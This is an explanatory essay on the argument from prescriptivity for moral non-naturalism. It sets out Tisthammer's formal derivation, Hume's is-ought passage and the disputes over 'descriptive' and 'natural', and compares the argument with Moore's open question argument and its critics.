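# The argument from prescriptivity for moral non-naturalism

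## The argument in outline and the words it turns on

The argument from prescriptivity is an argument in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It defends moral non-naturalism, the view that there are moral facts and that they are not natural facts, against moral naturalism, which holds that moral facts exist and are natural facts that we can investigate in much the same way as facts about chemistry or the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes naturalism as one of the most popular positions in metaethics, perhaps the most popular.

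The argument is as follows. Moral claims concern what people ought to do, and purely descriptive language cannot express that. Purely descriptive language can, however, express every natural fact. Therefore, moral facts are not natural facts.

If someone tortured an infant for fun, a doctor could describe the infant's injuries, a psychologist could describe the torturer's enjoyment, and a pollster could report how many people find the act appalling. According to a defender of the argument, all of these descriptions together still leave out the fact that nobody ought to do it.

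Wade Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, gives the fullest published version of the argument, as a logical derivation. It starts from what Tisthammer thinks ordinary speakers (the "folk" of the title) mean by "ought". Tisthammer applies the argument to obligation (what is right, wrong or required) and leaves goodness aside. The argument concludes only that moral facts about obligation are non-natural if the moral "ought" has the meaning Tisthammer gives it.

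### Which claims are prescriptive

Compare three claims:

- Bismuth has more protons than silicon.
- If Jill wants to pass the exam, she ought to study.
- You ought not to torture an infant for fun.

Only the claim about the infant counts as prescriptive. The proton claim describes two elements and contains no "ought". The claim about Jill does contain an "ought", but Tisthammer reads claims of this kind as shorthand for something like "as a matter of practical necessity, Jill needs to study to pass". This paraphrase drops the "ought" without losing any meaning, and it leaves a claim about cause and effect that a teacher could check against past results. By contrast, "Torturing an infant causes terrible suffering" is true but can't stand in for the claim about the infant, because it drops the "ought" and puts nothing in its place.

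Tisthammer calls an "ought" of this sort a "Humean ought". A plainer name is a prescriptive ought, an ought whose meaning is not purely descriptive. The definition is negative, and Tisthammer supports it by citing the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the notion behind the moral "ought" "too elementary to admit of any formal definition". It is also weaker than it may sound. A prescriptive ought can have descriptive features, for example that people who follow it usually do well out of it, as long as those are not its only features. This is easy to miss. Counter Apologist opens *Prescriptive Ought Part 2* (2017), a blog post against an informal version of the argument, by admitting to having earlier taken "prescriptive" to exclude any descriptive component.

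The claim about Jill is a hypothetical ought, which states what someone needs to do to reach a goal. The term comes from the "hypothetical imperative" of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. If Jill stops caring about the exam, the claim no longer gives her any reason to study. A categorical ought applies to people whatever their goals are. The claim about the infant applies even to a torturer who has no wish to be kind.

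"Categorical" and "prescriptive" are separate ideas, and a sentence's grammar is a poor guide to either. "If you promised to help, you ought to help" contains an "if", but the speaker is making an ordinary moral claim, which applies whether or not helping suits your plans. A rule can also apply regardless of what people want without being prescriptive. "You ought to move the bishop diagonally" may only report the rules of chess, which hold even for players who would rather move it some other way.

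Tisthammer means something stronger, an ought that gives people *reasons* independently of their goals, and finds it difficult to think of such an ought that is not prescriptive. This gives some support to reading the moral "ought" as prescriptive, at least for anyone who already believes that morality gives reasons even to people who do not care about it. Morality may not be the only source of such oughts. Counter Apologist points out that we ought to believe the conclusion of a valid argument with true premises, even if we want it to be false.

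### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The label "Humean" refers to the Scottish philosopher David Hume and to a single paragraph in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Book 3 of the *Treatise*, on morals, opens with the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. There Hume argues against philosophers who thought that reason alone can tell virtue from vice.

Hume first argues that morality moves people to act and reason alone never does, so moral rules cannot be conclusions of reason. He then argues that vice is not a relation that reasoning could demonstrate. If an oak's acorn grows into a sapling that outgrows and destroys the parent tree, the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Finally, he asks whether vice is a matter of fact, and invites the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will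 find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and find their own disapproval.

Hume's famous paragraph comes at the very end, almost as an afterthought. He notes that writers on morals use "is" and "is not" for a while, then begin, without comment, to connect every proposition with "ought" or "ought not". He writes that this "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and he asks for an explanation of how it could follow from relations that are "entirely different from it".

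Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" is one of his most disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers found in it a rule of logic, that no "ought" follows from premises containing only "is". Others think Hume was only adding to the case against reason as the source of morals. Tisthammer's argument does not depend on which reading is right. It uses Hume's remark that "ought" and "is" express different relations, which is a separate matter from whether one can be deduced from the other.

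Hume's own view of morality conflicts with non-naturalism, because he thinks moral evaluations arise from sentiment. In his discussion of murder, he writes that people who call an action vicious mean only that they feel blame when they contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes a moral claim a purely descriptive report of the speaker's psychology. Commentators disagree about how literally to take the passage, but on either reading, a non-naturalist who relies on Hume's paragraph on "ought" has to reject it.

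### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Philosophers use the word "descriptive" in two ways, and the argument goes wrong if the meaning shifts halfway through.

On Tisthammer's narrower use, language is descriptive if it contains claims about what is the case and none about what ought to be the case. The test is what a speaker asserts, not which words appear. "Sally believes that people ought to be kind" is descriptive because it is a claim about Sally's beliefs and leaves open whether people ought to be kind. This published definition improves on the rough vocabulary test that the argument's defender offered in the 2017 blog exchange. On that test, language is descriptive if it has no "ought"-type words or is synonymous with language that has none. The sentence about Sally might well fail that test, although its speaker is not prescribing anything.

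In the wider sense, a descriptive claim is one that represents how things are, and so is true or false. Horgan and Timmons, in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism*, explain descriptive content as "way-the-world-might-be content", and Bedke, in *Non-Descriptive Relativism*, pairs "descriptive" with "representational". It is less confusing to call such claims "fact-stating" and to keep "descriptive" for claims without any "ought".

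The proton claim is both descriptive and fact-stating, while the command "shut the door" is neither. A non-naturalist needs the claim about the infant to be fact-stating without being descriptive. It must be fact-stating because otherwise there would be no moral fact for the conclusion to be about. Tisthammer concedes in a note that the argument for non-naturalism may need the background assumption that moral facts exist. In *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, McPherson describes a position that non-naturalists share with many naturalists, that someone who says "it is wrong to torture babies" purports to be talking about real features of the world.

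The word "prescriptive" can mislead in the same way. In the argument from prescriptivity, a prescriptive claim is a true or false claim about what someone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, prescriptivists think that moral sentences are a kind of prescription or command. A non-naturalist cannot agree, since a command is not true or false and states no fact.

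Philosophers also use "descriptivism" for two different views. Tisthammer uses "moral descriptivism" for the view that moral facts are descriptive facts, which every non-naturalist denies. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, uses "descriptivism" for the view that moral claims aim to describe moral facts, and so counts the non-naturalists T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau as descriptivists.

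Some non-naturalists try to commit themselves to less than this. Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, defended a version on which there are moral truths but no extra part of reality makes them true. *A semantic challenge to non-realist cognitivism* (2020) asks what moral claims then mean and what their truth consists in, and doubts that the view, as it stands, has a more than trivial answer.

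### Sense and reference

The *reference* of an expression is the thing it picks out, and its *sense* is the way it presents that thing. "Water" and "H2O" have the same reference but different senses. People talked about water for millennia before anyone knew its chemical composition, so it is possible to understand the word "water" perfectly well and still wonder whether water is H2O. Chemists had to discover that it is, because no one could have learned it just by thinking about the word.

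This matters because the argument's first step is about sense. Even if every possible action were morally obligatory if and only if it had some descriptive quality Q, Q would still not give the meaning of "ought". In Tisthammer's example, "H2O" likewise does not give the meaning of "water".

Naturalists can accept all of this and reply that "wrong" and some descriptive phrase may differ in sense but express the same fact, just as "water" and "H2O" differ in sense but refer to the same substance. Heathwood (2013) explains in *Reductionism in Ethics* that a nonmoral fact is simply a fact that nonmoral words can express, so a single fact can be both moral and nonmoral. A claim about the meaning of "ought" does not by itself rule this out. The naturalist is proposing an identity, like that of water and H2O, whereas Tisthammer's Q only always accompanies obligation. The non-naturalist therefore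 has to show that moral and descriptive facts are distinct, not only that moral and descriptive words differ in meaning.

### What "natural" means

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of "natural", and Jonathan Dancy, whom Tisthammer quotes, thinks this has spoiled the whole debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight proposals, including that a natural property is one that the natural sciences study, one that people can know about only through experience, one that confers causal powers, or one that figures in laws of nature.

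Several proposals for what makes a property natural soon run into trouble. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) is the classic statement of non-naturalism, suggested that natural properties can exist in time by themselves. C. D. Broad replied that it is unclear how the roundness and brownness of a penny could do so, and Moore gave up the suggestion. If natural properties are the ones that scientists actually study, then a property that scientists happen never to discover is not natural, which is absurd. Philosophers' own labels are not much help either. Shafer-Landau holds that more basic natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, which sounds like naturalism, but identifies as a non-naturalist on the ground that we know moral truths by intuition and reflection, not by scientific methods. Some critics say Shafer-Landau is a naturalist after all.

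Tisthammer adapts a definition from Robert Adams, on which a natural fact is one that can be stated fully in the language of psychology and the natural sciences. This definition makes it easy to move from "natural" to "descriptive", because the language of physics, chemistry and psychology seems to contain no claims about what ought to be.

Other definitions make non-naturalism harder to establish. Heathwood prefers to define natural properties as those that have causal effects, or those that people can discover empirically. By that standard, goodness might be natural because it helps explain events we observe, even if "good" and other moral words are the only words we have for it.

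Counter Apologist made the same complaint in 2017, saying that whether descriptive statements can express all natural facts is "literally what is in contention". The defender replied that this was how the argument defined "natural", and that other definitions would give other results. That is a fair reply, but it protects the step only against people who accept the definition, and naturalists don't have to accept it.

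### Who rejects which step

One-term naturalists, to use Dancy's label, hold that moral facts are natural whether or not descriptive terms can express them. They do not assume that a property is natural only if wholly non-normative terms could express it, an assumption Väyrynen (2021) calls "non-normative representability" in *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms*. Two-term naturalists accept that assumption and look for descriptive terms to express moral properties. Peter Railton, for example, proposes that to be wrong is to fail to maximally promote everyone's objective interests, impartially considered.

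The remaining opponents deny that there are moral facts. Non-cognitivists think that moral sentences mainly express attitudes or prescriptions. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims try to state facts but always fail. Wouter Kalf, in a doctoral thesis at Leeds, defends this view by arguing that moral claims commit speakers to a kind of categorical requirement that does not exist. Both groups can agree with the non-naturalist that descriptive language cannot express what moral claims express.

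| Position | Do moral claims aim to state facts? | "Descriptive language cannot express what moral claims express" | "Descriptive language can express every natural fact" | "There are moral facts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalists who use the argument | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One-term naturalists | Yes | Can accept | Reject | Accept |
| Two-term naturalists | Yes | Reject: different words can express the same fact | Accept | Accept |
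| Non-cognitivists | No | Accept | Can accept | Reject |
| Error theorists | Yes, but they never succeed | Accept | Can accept | Reject |

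## The argument step by step

Tisthammer calls the full version the Folk Moral Semantics Argument. It has four premises, and Tisthammer regards three of them as true by definition, so the argument depends heavily on its definitions.

### Three definitions

The philosopher of religion Robert Adams defined a natural fact as one that can be fully stated in the language of psychology and the natural sciences, and he used this definition in an argument for the existence of God. In *Moral Arguments for Theistic Belief*, Adams (1979) proposed that for an act to be wrong is for it to go against the commands of a loving God. He counted it in the theory's favour that it makes moral facts non-natural, since no one could state in the language of those sciences that God forbids something. Tisthammer adopts the definition without the theology.

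The "language" of a science here is a type of language, not the list of words scientists currently have. Physicists coined "quark" in the twentieth century, but the word joined a language that was already about space, time, matter and their interactions. Tisthammer also means the test to be conceptual, not practical, so it doesn't matter that no human vocabulary is large enough to state every physical fact. Finally, Tisthammer holds the subject matter of each science fixed as we understand it now. Otherwise, if physicists took up metaphysics, metaphysical facts would become natural.

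Adams later used a looser definition. Sullivan (2006), in *Adams' Open-Question Argument Against Ethical Naturalism*, quotes him as counting a property as natural if the natural sciences, including psychology and the other social sciences, mention it or will mention it in their best development. On that definition, nobody could be sure today that every natural fact is descriptive, because that depends on what future scientists say. Tisthammer's version avoids this problem.

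A descriptive fact is one that someone could state entirely in descriptive language. Tisthammer borrows from the logician Alfred Tarski to explain what it is to state a fact. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, so the sentence "snow is white" states the fact that snow is white.

On Tisthammer's folk moral semantics, the moral "ought" is a prescriptive ought. Anyone who uses the word this way can tell from its meaning alone that moral oughts are not purely descriptive. G. E. Moore's better-known argument instead relies on a question that the meanings of words leave open. Tisthammer defines folk moral semantics by its content, so despite the name, it is a further claim that ordinary people use it.

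### The four premises

The formal version uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A(x) | x is a fact |
| NL(x) | The language of psychology and the natural sciences can fully express what x is |
| DL(x) | Descriptive language can fully express what x is |
| NA(x) | x is a natural fact, which is short for "NL(x) and A(x)" |
| DA(x) | x is a descriptive fact, which is short for "DL(x) and A(x)" |
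| MA(x) | x is a moral fact about obligation |
| F | Moral claims about obligation use "ought" in the folk sense |

A(x) is a placeholder, and a reader may instead take it to mean "x is a property" or "x is a relation", with matching changes to NA, DA and MA. Tisthammer leaves this open because some philosophers who believe in morality doubt that there are moral properties.

In the premises, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

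1. ∀x[NA(x) → (NL(x) ∧ A(x))]. Every natural fact is a fact that the language of psychology and the natural sciences can fully express.
2. ∀x[NL(x) → DL(x)]. Descriptive language can fully express whatever the language of psychology and the natural sciences can.
3. ∀x[(DL(x) ∧ A(x)) → DA(x)]. Any fact that descriptive language can fully express is a descriptive fact.
4. F → ∀x[MA(x) → ¬DA(x)]. If moral claims about obligation use "ought" in the folk sense, then no moral fact about obligation is a descriptive fact.

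The conclusion is F → ∀x[MA(x) → ¬NA(x)], which means that if moral claims about obligation use "ought" in the folk sense, then no moral fact about obligation is a natural fact.

### The derivation

Tisthammer's derivation runs to 24 lines, counting the premises, but the reasoning has only three stages.

Let *a* be any natural fact. By premise 1, the language of psychology and the natural sciences can fully express *a*. By premise 2, descriptive language can also fully express *a*, so by premise 3, *a* is a descriptive fact. Since *a* could be any natural fact, every natural fact is a descriptive fact. Tisthammer also uses this intermediate result in a separate argument that naturalists ought to be moral descriptivists.

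Now suppose that F is true. By premise 4, no moral fact about obligation is descriptive.

If every natural fact is descriptive, then a fact that is not descriptive cannot be natural, just as a dry car means it isn't raining if rain always makes the car wet. So no moral fact about obligation is natural. Because we supposed F to reach this, the conclusion is that if F, then no moral fact about obligation is natural.

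Tisthammer gives "You should not set cats on fire" as an example of a sentence that might contain a prescriptive ought. Suppose it is a moral fact that you ought not to set a cat on fire, and that this fact is natural. Then scientists could state it in full in their own terms, with as complicated a combination as they like of the chemistry of combustion, the burns, the cat's pain and the distress of the people watching. Any such statement would be a claim about what is the case, so the fact would be descriptive. But on the folk meaning of "ought", the fact is not descriptive, so it cannot be natural. By contrast, the fact that the burnt cat is in pain is descriptive, and scientists can state it. Premise 4 does not apply to it because it is not a fact about obligation.

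In the 2017 blog exchange with Counter Apologist, the argument's defender put the same reasoning in three lines: all natural facts are purely descriptive, moral ought facts are not, and so moral ought facts are not natural. The formal version splits the first line into premises 1, 2 and 3. This is an improvement because it shows that premise 2, the claim about the language of science, is the one that needs defending, while premises 1 and 3 only spell out definitions.

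The derivation is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or one of the definitions.

### The premises that are true by definition

Tisthammer proves premises 1 and 3 as small theorems before the argument begins. Each proof takes a few lines, because NA(x) abbreviates "NL(x) and A(x)" and DA(x) abbreviates "DL(x) and A(x)". Anyone who accepts these abbreviations must therefore accept both premises.

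Tisthammer thinks premise 4 is also true by definition, because folk moral semantics requires that moral oughts are not descriptive oughts. This claim is less secure, because the definition is about what a word means and the premise is about facts. Two-term naturalists, who think that moral and descriptive words can express the same fact, will say that the premise doesn't follow from the definition.

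Adams would have had doubts here too. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, Adams (1979) holds that analysing concepts can show that wrongness is whatever property best fills a certain role, but not which property that is. In his other paper from that year, he compares "wrong" with "hot" and "electrically charged", whose ordinary meanings do not tell us everything about the nature of heat or charge. Adams can therefore identify wrongness with being contrary to God's commands without claiming that atheists have God in mind when they call something wrong.

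Premise 4 even seems to count against Adams's own theory. "God forbids cruelty" reports what God does, much as "Sally believes that people ought to be kind" reports what Sally believes, so by Tisthammer's test it is descriptive. If no moral fact about obligation is descriptive, then the wrongness of cruelty cannot consist in God's forbidding it, even though God's forbidding it is a non-natural fact. The argument's defender had a possible reply in the exchange with Counter Apologist. If it is part of God's nature that God ought, in the prescriptive sense, to be obeyed, then no purely descriptive account of God is complete. But then God's commands do not explain the prescriptive ought, because it is already part of God's nature.

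So premise 4 rules out every theory that identifies facts about obligation with descriptive facts, whether natural or supernatural. It rules out naturalism only when combined with premise 2.

### Is the language of science descriptive?

Tisthammer defends premise 2 by arguing that the natural sciences study only the physical characteristics of the physical world, and that it seems clear scientists could at least restate their claims in non-normative terms. Tisthammer calls this "nearly a truism" and thinks it would still hold if physics and chemistry were complete. Biologists do say that a heart is *supposed* to pump blood, but this is compatible with the premise because they can restate it as a claim about what hearts do and how that helped animals survive.

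Premise 2 is harder to defend for psychology. Tisthammer argues that psychologists study descriptive facts about behaviour, the mind and its functions, and stipulates this conception of psychology for readers who hold a different one. This stipulation makes the psychological half of premise 2 true by definition as well.

Some philosophers have a different conception. In *Resisting normativism in psychology*, Rey (2007) uses "normativism" for the claim that any adequate theory of states such as thinking, judging and preferring involves considerations of value that are not essential to the natural sciences. Donald Davidson held a view of this general kind. Roughly, he thought we cannot attribute beliefs to people without treating them as largely rational, and rationality is a normative standard. According to *The Normativity of Intentionality*, a paper on Davidson, he thought this normative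 element could not be eliminated from the attribution of thoughts to anyone.

Davidson's view may not undermine premise 2, because he also thought that belief reports are descriptive despite their normative element. Someone who says that Sally believes it is raining makes a claim about what is the case, even if they relied on standards of rationality to work out what she believes.

A stronger normativism, on which facts about what people think are not descriptive, would cause trouble. Tisthammer's stipulation would keep premise 2 true by excluding those facts from psychology. Unless the natural sciences could state them, they would then not be natural facts either. Moral facts would be non-natural in the same way as the fact that Sally prefers tea to coffee, which would worry few naturalists.

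The physical half of the premise has a similar weakness. Tisthammer stipulates that the natural sciences cover the entire physical realm, so any fact exclusively about that realm is natural. A one-term naturalist might say that the fact that you ought not to set a cat on fire is exclusively about the physical realm, since it concerns only you, the cat and the fire. By the stipulation, this fact would be natural, and premise 2 would imply that it is descriptive. This naturalist will reply that premise 2 is false, and calling it "nearly a truism" will not persuade anyone who believes there are natural facts about what people ought to do.

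### Reasons that do not depend on goals

The case for reading the moral "ought" as prescriptive also draws on the idea that morality gives people reasons whatever their goals are. Tisthammer calls this idea the "categoricity desideratum" and cites Jordan's 2011 paper *Some Metaethical Desiderata and the Conceptual Resources of Theism*, which argues that theists are especially well placed to develop a robust moral realism.

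The argument starts by assuming that if a fact makes a choice proper and appropriate, then that fact is a reason to make the choice. Suppose you ought, in the prescriptive sense, to help an injured stranger. The fact that you ought to help makes helping proper and appropriate, so it gives you a reason to help. If you ought to help whatever your goals are, as moral objectivists believe, then this fact gives you a reason to help whatever your goals are, which a hypothetical ought cannot do.

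Tisthammer claims only that the prescriptive reading would *potentially* help, and this caution is right, because an ought can be prescriptive and still depend on people's goals. For example, someone might hold, as a basic truth about how to live, that everyone ought to pursue whatever they most want. This "ought" doesn't report anyone's desires, but what it requires of each person depends on what that person wants. So prescriptivity alone doesn't make an ought independent of goals. In Tisthammer's argument, that independence comes from moral objectivism.

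Supporting the folk reading also requires the reverse claim, that *only* a prescriptive ought could give people such reasons. Tisthammer finds it difficult to think of any other kind of ought that would, which is some evidence for this claim. But a naturalist who thinks that facts about suffering give everyone reasons will have no such difficulty. Tisthammer acknowledges in a note that naturalists might have something "close enough" to this kind of authority.

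### What the conclusion leaves out

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because an "if … then" statement in this kind of logic is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Maverick Christian (2018), a blog post that introduces an earlier version of the argument to general readers, gives the example "If there is a married bachelor, then Minnesota is awesome", which is true because there are no married bachelors.

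Tisthammer's conclusion could be true for equally unhelpful reasons. If people do not use the moral "ought" in the folk sense, F is false and the conclusion is automatically true. The conclusion is also true if there are no moral facts, since then no moral fact is natural, just as no unicorn lives in London. An error theorist could therefore accept all 24 lines of the argument.

To get from here to moral non-naturalism, one needs two more premises:

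- Moral claims about obligation do use "ought" in the folk sense.
- There is at least one moral fact about obligation.

Together, the two premises entail that at least one moral fact is not natural. Neither premise is true by definition. Supporting the claim about meaning requires evidence of how people use moral words. Naturalists and non-naturalists both accept that there are moral facts, so they can take this for granted when arguing with each other, but not with non-cognitivists or error theorists.

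Tisthammer concludes that there is a good case for non-naturalism for "the moral realist who adopts folk moral semantics". The realist already believes in moral facts, and adopting the folk semantics supplies the claim about meaning.

Tisthammer illustrates the conditional with a made-up word. If "blarg" means "supernatural deity", a blarg is non-natural, and if it means "carbon atom", a blarg is natural. Likewise, whether facts about obligation are natural depends on what we mean by "obligation".

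This is correct, but the comparison has limits. If we define "blarg" as "supernatural deity", we settle what a blarg would be and leave open whether any exist. Since nobody used the word before, we can give it either meaning without making a mistake. But "morally wrong" has been in use for centuries. A naturalist who gives it a purely descriptive meaning risks changing the subject, and a non-naturalist who gives it a prescriptive one has to show that it already had that meaning.

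### How much a definition can establish

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning without any commitment to how people used it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given the definition, we can be certain that raimexes are rational. The entry also describes a requirement called conservativeness, which is that a stipulation should not let us establish essentially new claims, so introducing a word should not be enough to find out anything about the moon.

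If Tisthammer's definition of "natural fact" is purely stipulative, it should be possible to state what the argument proves without the word "natural". It proves roughly that if descriptive language cannot fully express facts about obligation, and psychology and the natural sciences use only descriptive language, then they cannot fully express those facts.

Two-term naturalists deny that descriptive language falls short in this way, so the restated claim still matters in the debate with them. But a one-term naturalist can accept it and add that facts about obligation are part of the natural world anyway. To rule this out, the non-naturalist has to define "natural" to match what the naturalist means by the word, and the definition is then no longer a mere stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a definition aims to fit existing usage, a lack of fit is an objection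 to it.

Tisthammer argues that the definition fits. "Natural" ordinarily means something like "part of the natural world", and the natural world is exactly what the natural sciences aim to study, so it is hard to see what natural fact could fall outside their subject matter. Tisthammer concludes that a naturalism that places the moral ought outside that subject matter is just non-naturalism under another name.

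This is a good reason to think that all natural facts lie within the *subject matter* of the sciences, but a weaker reason to think that the *language* of the sciences can express them all. Cats, fires and people are well within that subject matter, yet it is at least not obvious that every fact about them can be stated in the vocabulary of a science such as chemistry or psychology.

Tisthammer also warns that a naturalist who uses "ought" descriptively and a non-naturalist who does not may talk past each other. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell when this is happening. A dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and people argue about whether the man "goes round"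 the squirrel. They agree about how both moved, so once they settle what they mean by "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

Some disputes about naturalism could be like this. Suppose Ann uses "wrong" to mean "harmful to people's interests overall" and Ben uses it in the folk sense. If Ann agrees that there are things nobody ought to do in Ben's sense, and they differ only over whether to call those things or the harmful ones "wrong", their dispute is verbal. But Ann probably doubts that there are any oughts of Ben's kind. If so, they will still disagree however carefully they define their words, and Tisthammer's argument gives Ann no reason to change her mind, because it is not meant to show that such oughts exist.

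The choice of word also matters. Chalmers points out that a verbal question can have serious practical consequences when a word carries normative associations, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. "Wrong" is another such word. If Ann keeps condemning people as wrongdoers, most of her listeners will take her to mean that those people ought to have acted differently, whatever their own goals, and not only that they damaged people's interests.

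## Moore's open question argument compared

Tisthammer's argument belongs to what Tisthammer calls the Normativity Objection, a family of arguments that moral facts are, in the philosopher David Enoch's phrase, "just too different" from natural facts to be natural facts themselves. The best known is G. E. Moore's open question argument, and Tisthammer describes the new argument as in one sense its opposite.

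Both arguments depend on whether understanding the words in a question is enough to answer it. "He is a bachelor, but is he married?" is a closed question, because anyone who understands "bachelor" can answer it. "He is a bachelor, but is he under forty?" is an open question, because someone can understand every word and still not know the answer.

### Moore's argument

Moore (1903) argues in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that nobody can define "good". By a definition he means an account of a thing's parts and how they fit together, not an account of how English speakers use a word. We can define a horse this way, by its legs, head, heart, liver and their arrangement, and even a chimaera, which nobody has ever seen. We can't define yellow this way, because it has no such parts. Physicists can describe the light vibrations that go with yellow, but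 those vibrations are not what we see or what we mean by the word. Moore thinks goodness is simple in the same way.

Moore accepts that all good things may have some other property in common, just as all yellow things produce a certain kind of vibration in the light. He thinks ethics aims to discover such properties. But he objects to philosophers who find a property that accompanies goodness and conclude that it *is* goodness, a mistake he calls the "naturalistic fallacy".

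Moore argues against them in section 13. The steps below apply his argument to the suggestion that "good" means "pleasant". Moore leaves some steps unstated, and Pigden spells out several of these in *Identifying Goodness*.

1. "Are pleasant things good?" is an open question.
2. "Are pleasant things pleasant?" is a closed question.
3. If "good" meant "pleasant", these would be the same question, and every competent speaker could see this on reflection.
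4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. Words with different meanings stand for different properties.
6. So goodness is not the property of being pleasant.
7. The same reasoning works for every other natural property, so goodness is not a natural property.

Moore presents the early steps as an experiment readers can do themselves. Anyone who asks whether pleasure is good will find that "he is not merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant".

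Moore also tries the experiment on a more sophisticated definition, that good things are the things we desire to desire. If A is such a thing, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" seems as easy to understand as "Is A good?" But on the proposed definition it means "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore thinks we plainly have nothing so complicated in mind. This is weaker evidence than the pleasure example, because a correct definition can also turn a simple question into a complicated one. Few people who ask "Is he her uncle's uncle?" are thinking about all the relations between siblings and their children that the question involves.

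Two sections before the open question argument, Moore argues that naturalists who define "good" cannot say what they want to say. If "good" means "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" tells us only that pleasure is pleasure, although hedonists offer it as advice about how to live. A philosopher who defines "good" as "pleasant" also cannot argue with one who defines it as "desired". Moore compares them to two people who define "triangle" as "circle" and as "straight line". Each can prove only that the other disagrees, so their dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense.

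Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concludes that Moore showed some naturalists to be inconsistent but did not disprove naturalism. A hedonist can treat "good" as another word for "pleasant" or claim to have discovered that pleasure is good, but cannot consistently do both.

### What critics reject

Frankena (1939), in *The naturalistic fallacy*, objected that Moore's charge of fallacy assumes what he ought to prove. Treating goodness and pleasantness as one property is a mistake only if they are two, and a hedonist who identifies them denies this. Moore therefore has to show that they are two properties before he can call the identification a fallacy, and once he has shown that, he no longer needs the charge.

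Moore's own remarks support Frankena. Moore says that defining pleasure as the sensation of red would be the same fallacy, and that he doesn't care what we call it. So by "fallacy" he means confusing any two things, and whether naturalists have done that is the point in dispute. But Frankena's objection is better against the label "fallacy" than against the open question test, which is meant to provide evidence that there are two properties.

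Step 3 of the experiment is a problem because it assumes that competent speakers can always tell on reflection whether two expressions mean the same. Pigden traces this objection to Casimir Lewy, who drew on the paradox of analysis. If step 3 is right, competent speakers can already see that a correct analysis of a concept is correct, so no correct analysis can tell them anything new. Anyone who thinks that an analysis can be both correct and informative therefore has to give up step 3. This is a difficulty for Moore, who spent much of his life on analyses.

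Pigden repairs the argument by weakening it. If some competent speakers can conceive of something that is pleasant but not good, this is evidence, though not conclusive, that the words differ in meaning. Philosophers have tried many natural definitions of "good" and none has passed this test, so *probably* no natural expression means the same as "good".

Even if this is right, it supports the argument only as far as step 4. Step 5, which moves from words to properties, faces an objection based on the distinction between sense and reference. Bob Durrant pointed out in 1970 that "yellow" and "of the colour of daffodils in the springtime" differ in sense but designate the same property. "Good" and some natural expression might do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property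 or thought that what is true of one is true of the other. Many naturalists have since accepted that "good" has no natural definition and hoped to *discover* what goodness is, as chemists discovered what water is.

Pigden doubts that anyone could make such a discovery. Physicists could identify heat with the average energy of moving molecules because they already understood "heat" as whatever makes things feel hot, raises thermometer readings and melts solids. They then found out what does this. To do the same for goodness, we would need to know from the meaning of "good" what goodness characteristically causes, and that would already give us a naturalistic analysis of "good". So naturalists could make the discovery only if they already had an analysis that made it unnecessary.

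A naturalist could reply that "good" has no such meaning and works like a name our ancestors gave to some natural property. Pigden answers that the parents of a baby named Jonah could not have been wrong about which baby was Jonah, because they decided what to call him. If "good" worked this way, our ancestors could hardly have been wrong about which property goodness is, but it seems they could have been.

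However, Pigden's conclusion is only about what we can prove. He accepts that goodness might be identical with a natural property even if nobody could ever show this by empirical research, whereas step 6 requires that goodness not be identical with any natural property.

Nicholas Sturgeon's 2003 objection concerns step 7. As Väyrynen explains it, we know from the start that "good" stands for the same property as "good", so "Are good things good?" is a closed question. If naturalists are right, "good" names a natural property, so it belongs on the list of expressions that Moore should test. Moore can therefore rule out every natural property only if he leaves "good" off the list, which means assuming that it does not name a natural property.

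Sturgeon suspects that critics of naturalism missed this because they assumed that a natural property must have some non-ethical name. This is a version of the assumption Väyrynen calls non-normative representability.

Moore's account of nature does not justify leaving "good" off the list. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he defines nature as the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology. This is close to Tisthammer's definition, but it concerns what scientists study and doesn't mention the language in which they could state it. He excluded goodness from nature by testing whether it exists in time, a test he later gave up.

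### Narrower versions

More recent defenders have kept only the part of the argument that concerns meaning. In *Semantic Naturalism and the New Naturalistic Fallacy*, Susana Nuccetelli and Gary Seay distinguish semantic from metaphysical naturalism. Semantic naturalists hold that moral words can be reduced to descriptive words by analyzing their meaning. Metaphysical naturalists hold that moral properties reduce to natural properties, whatever the words mean. Nuccetelli and Seay direct their revised argument only at semantic naturalism and allow that metaphysical naturalism might be true.

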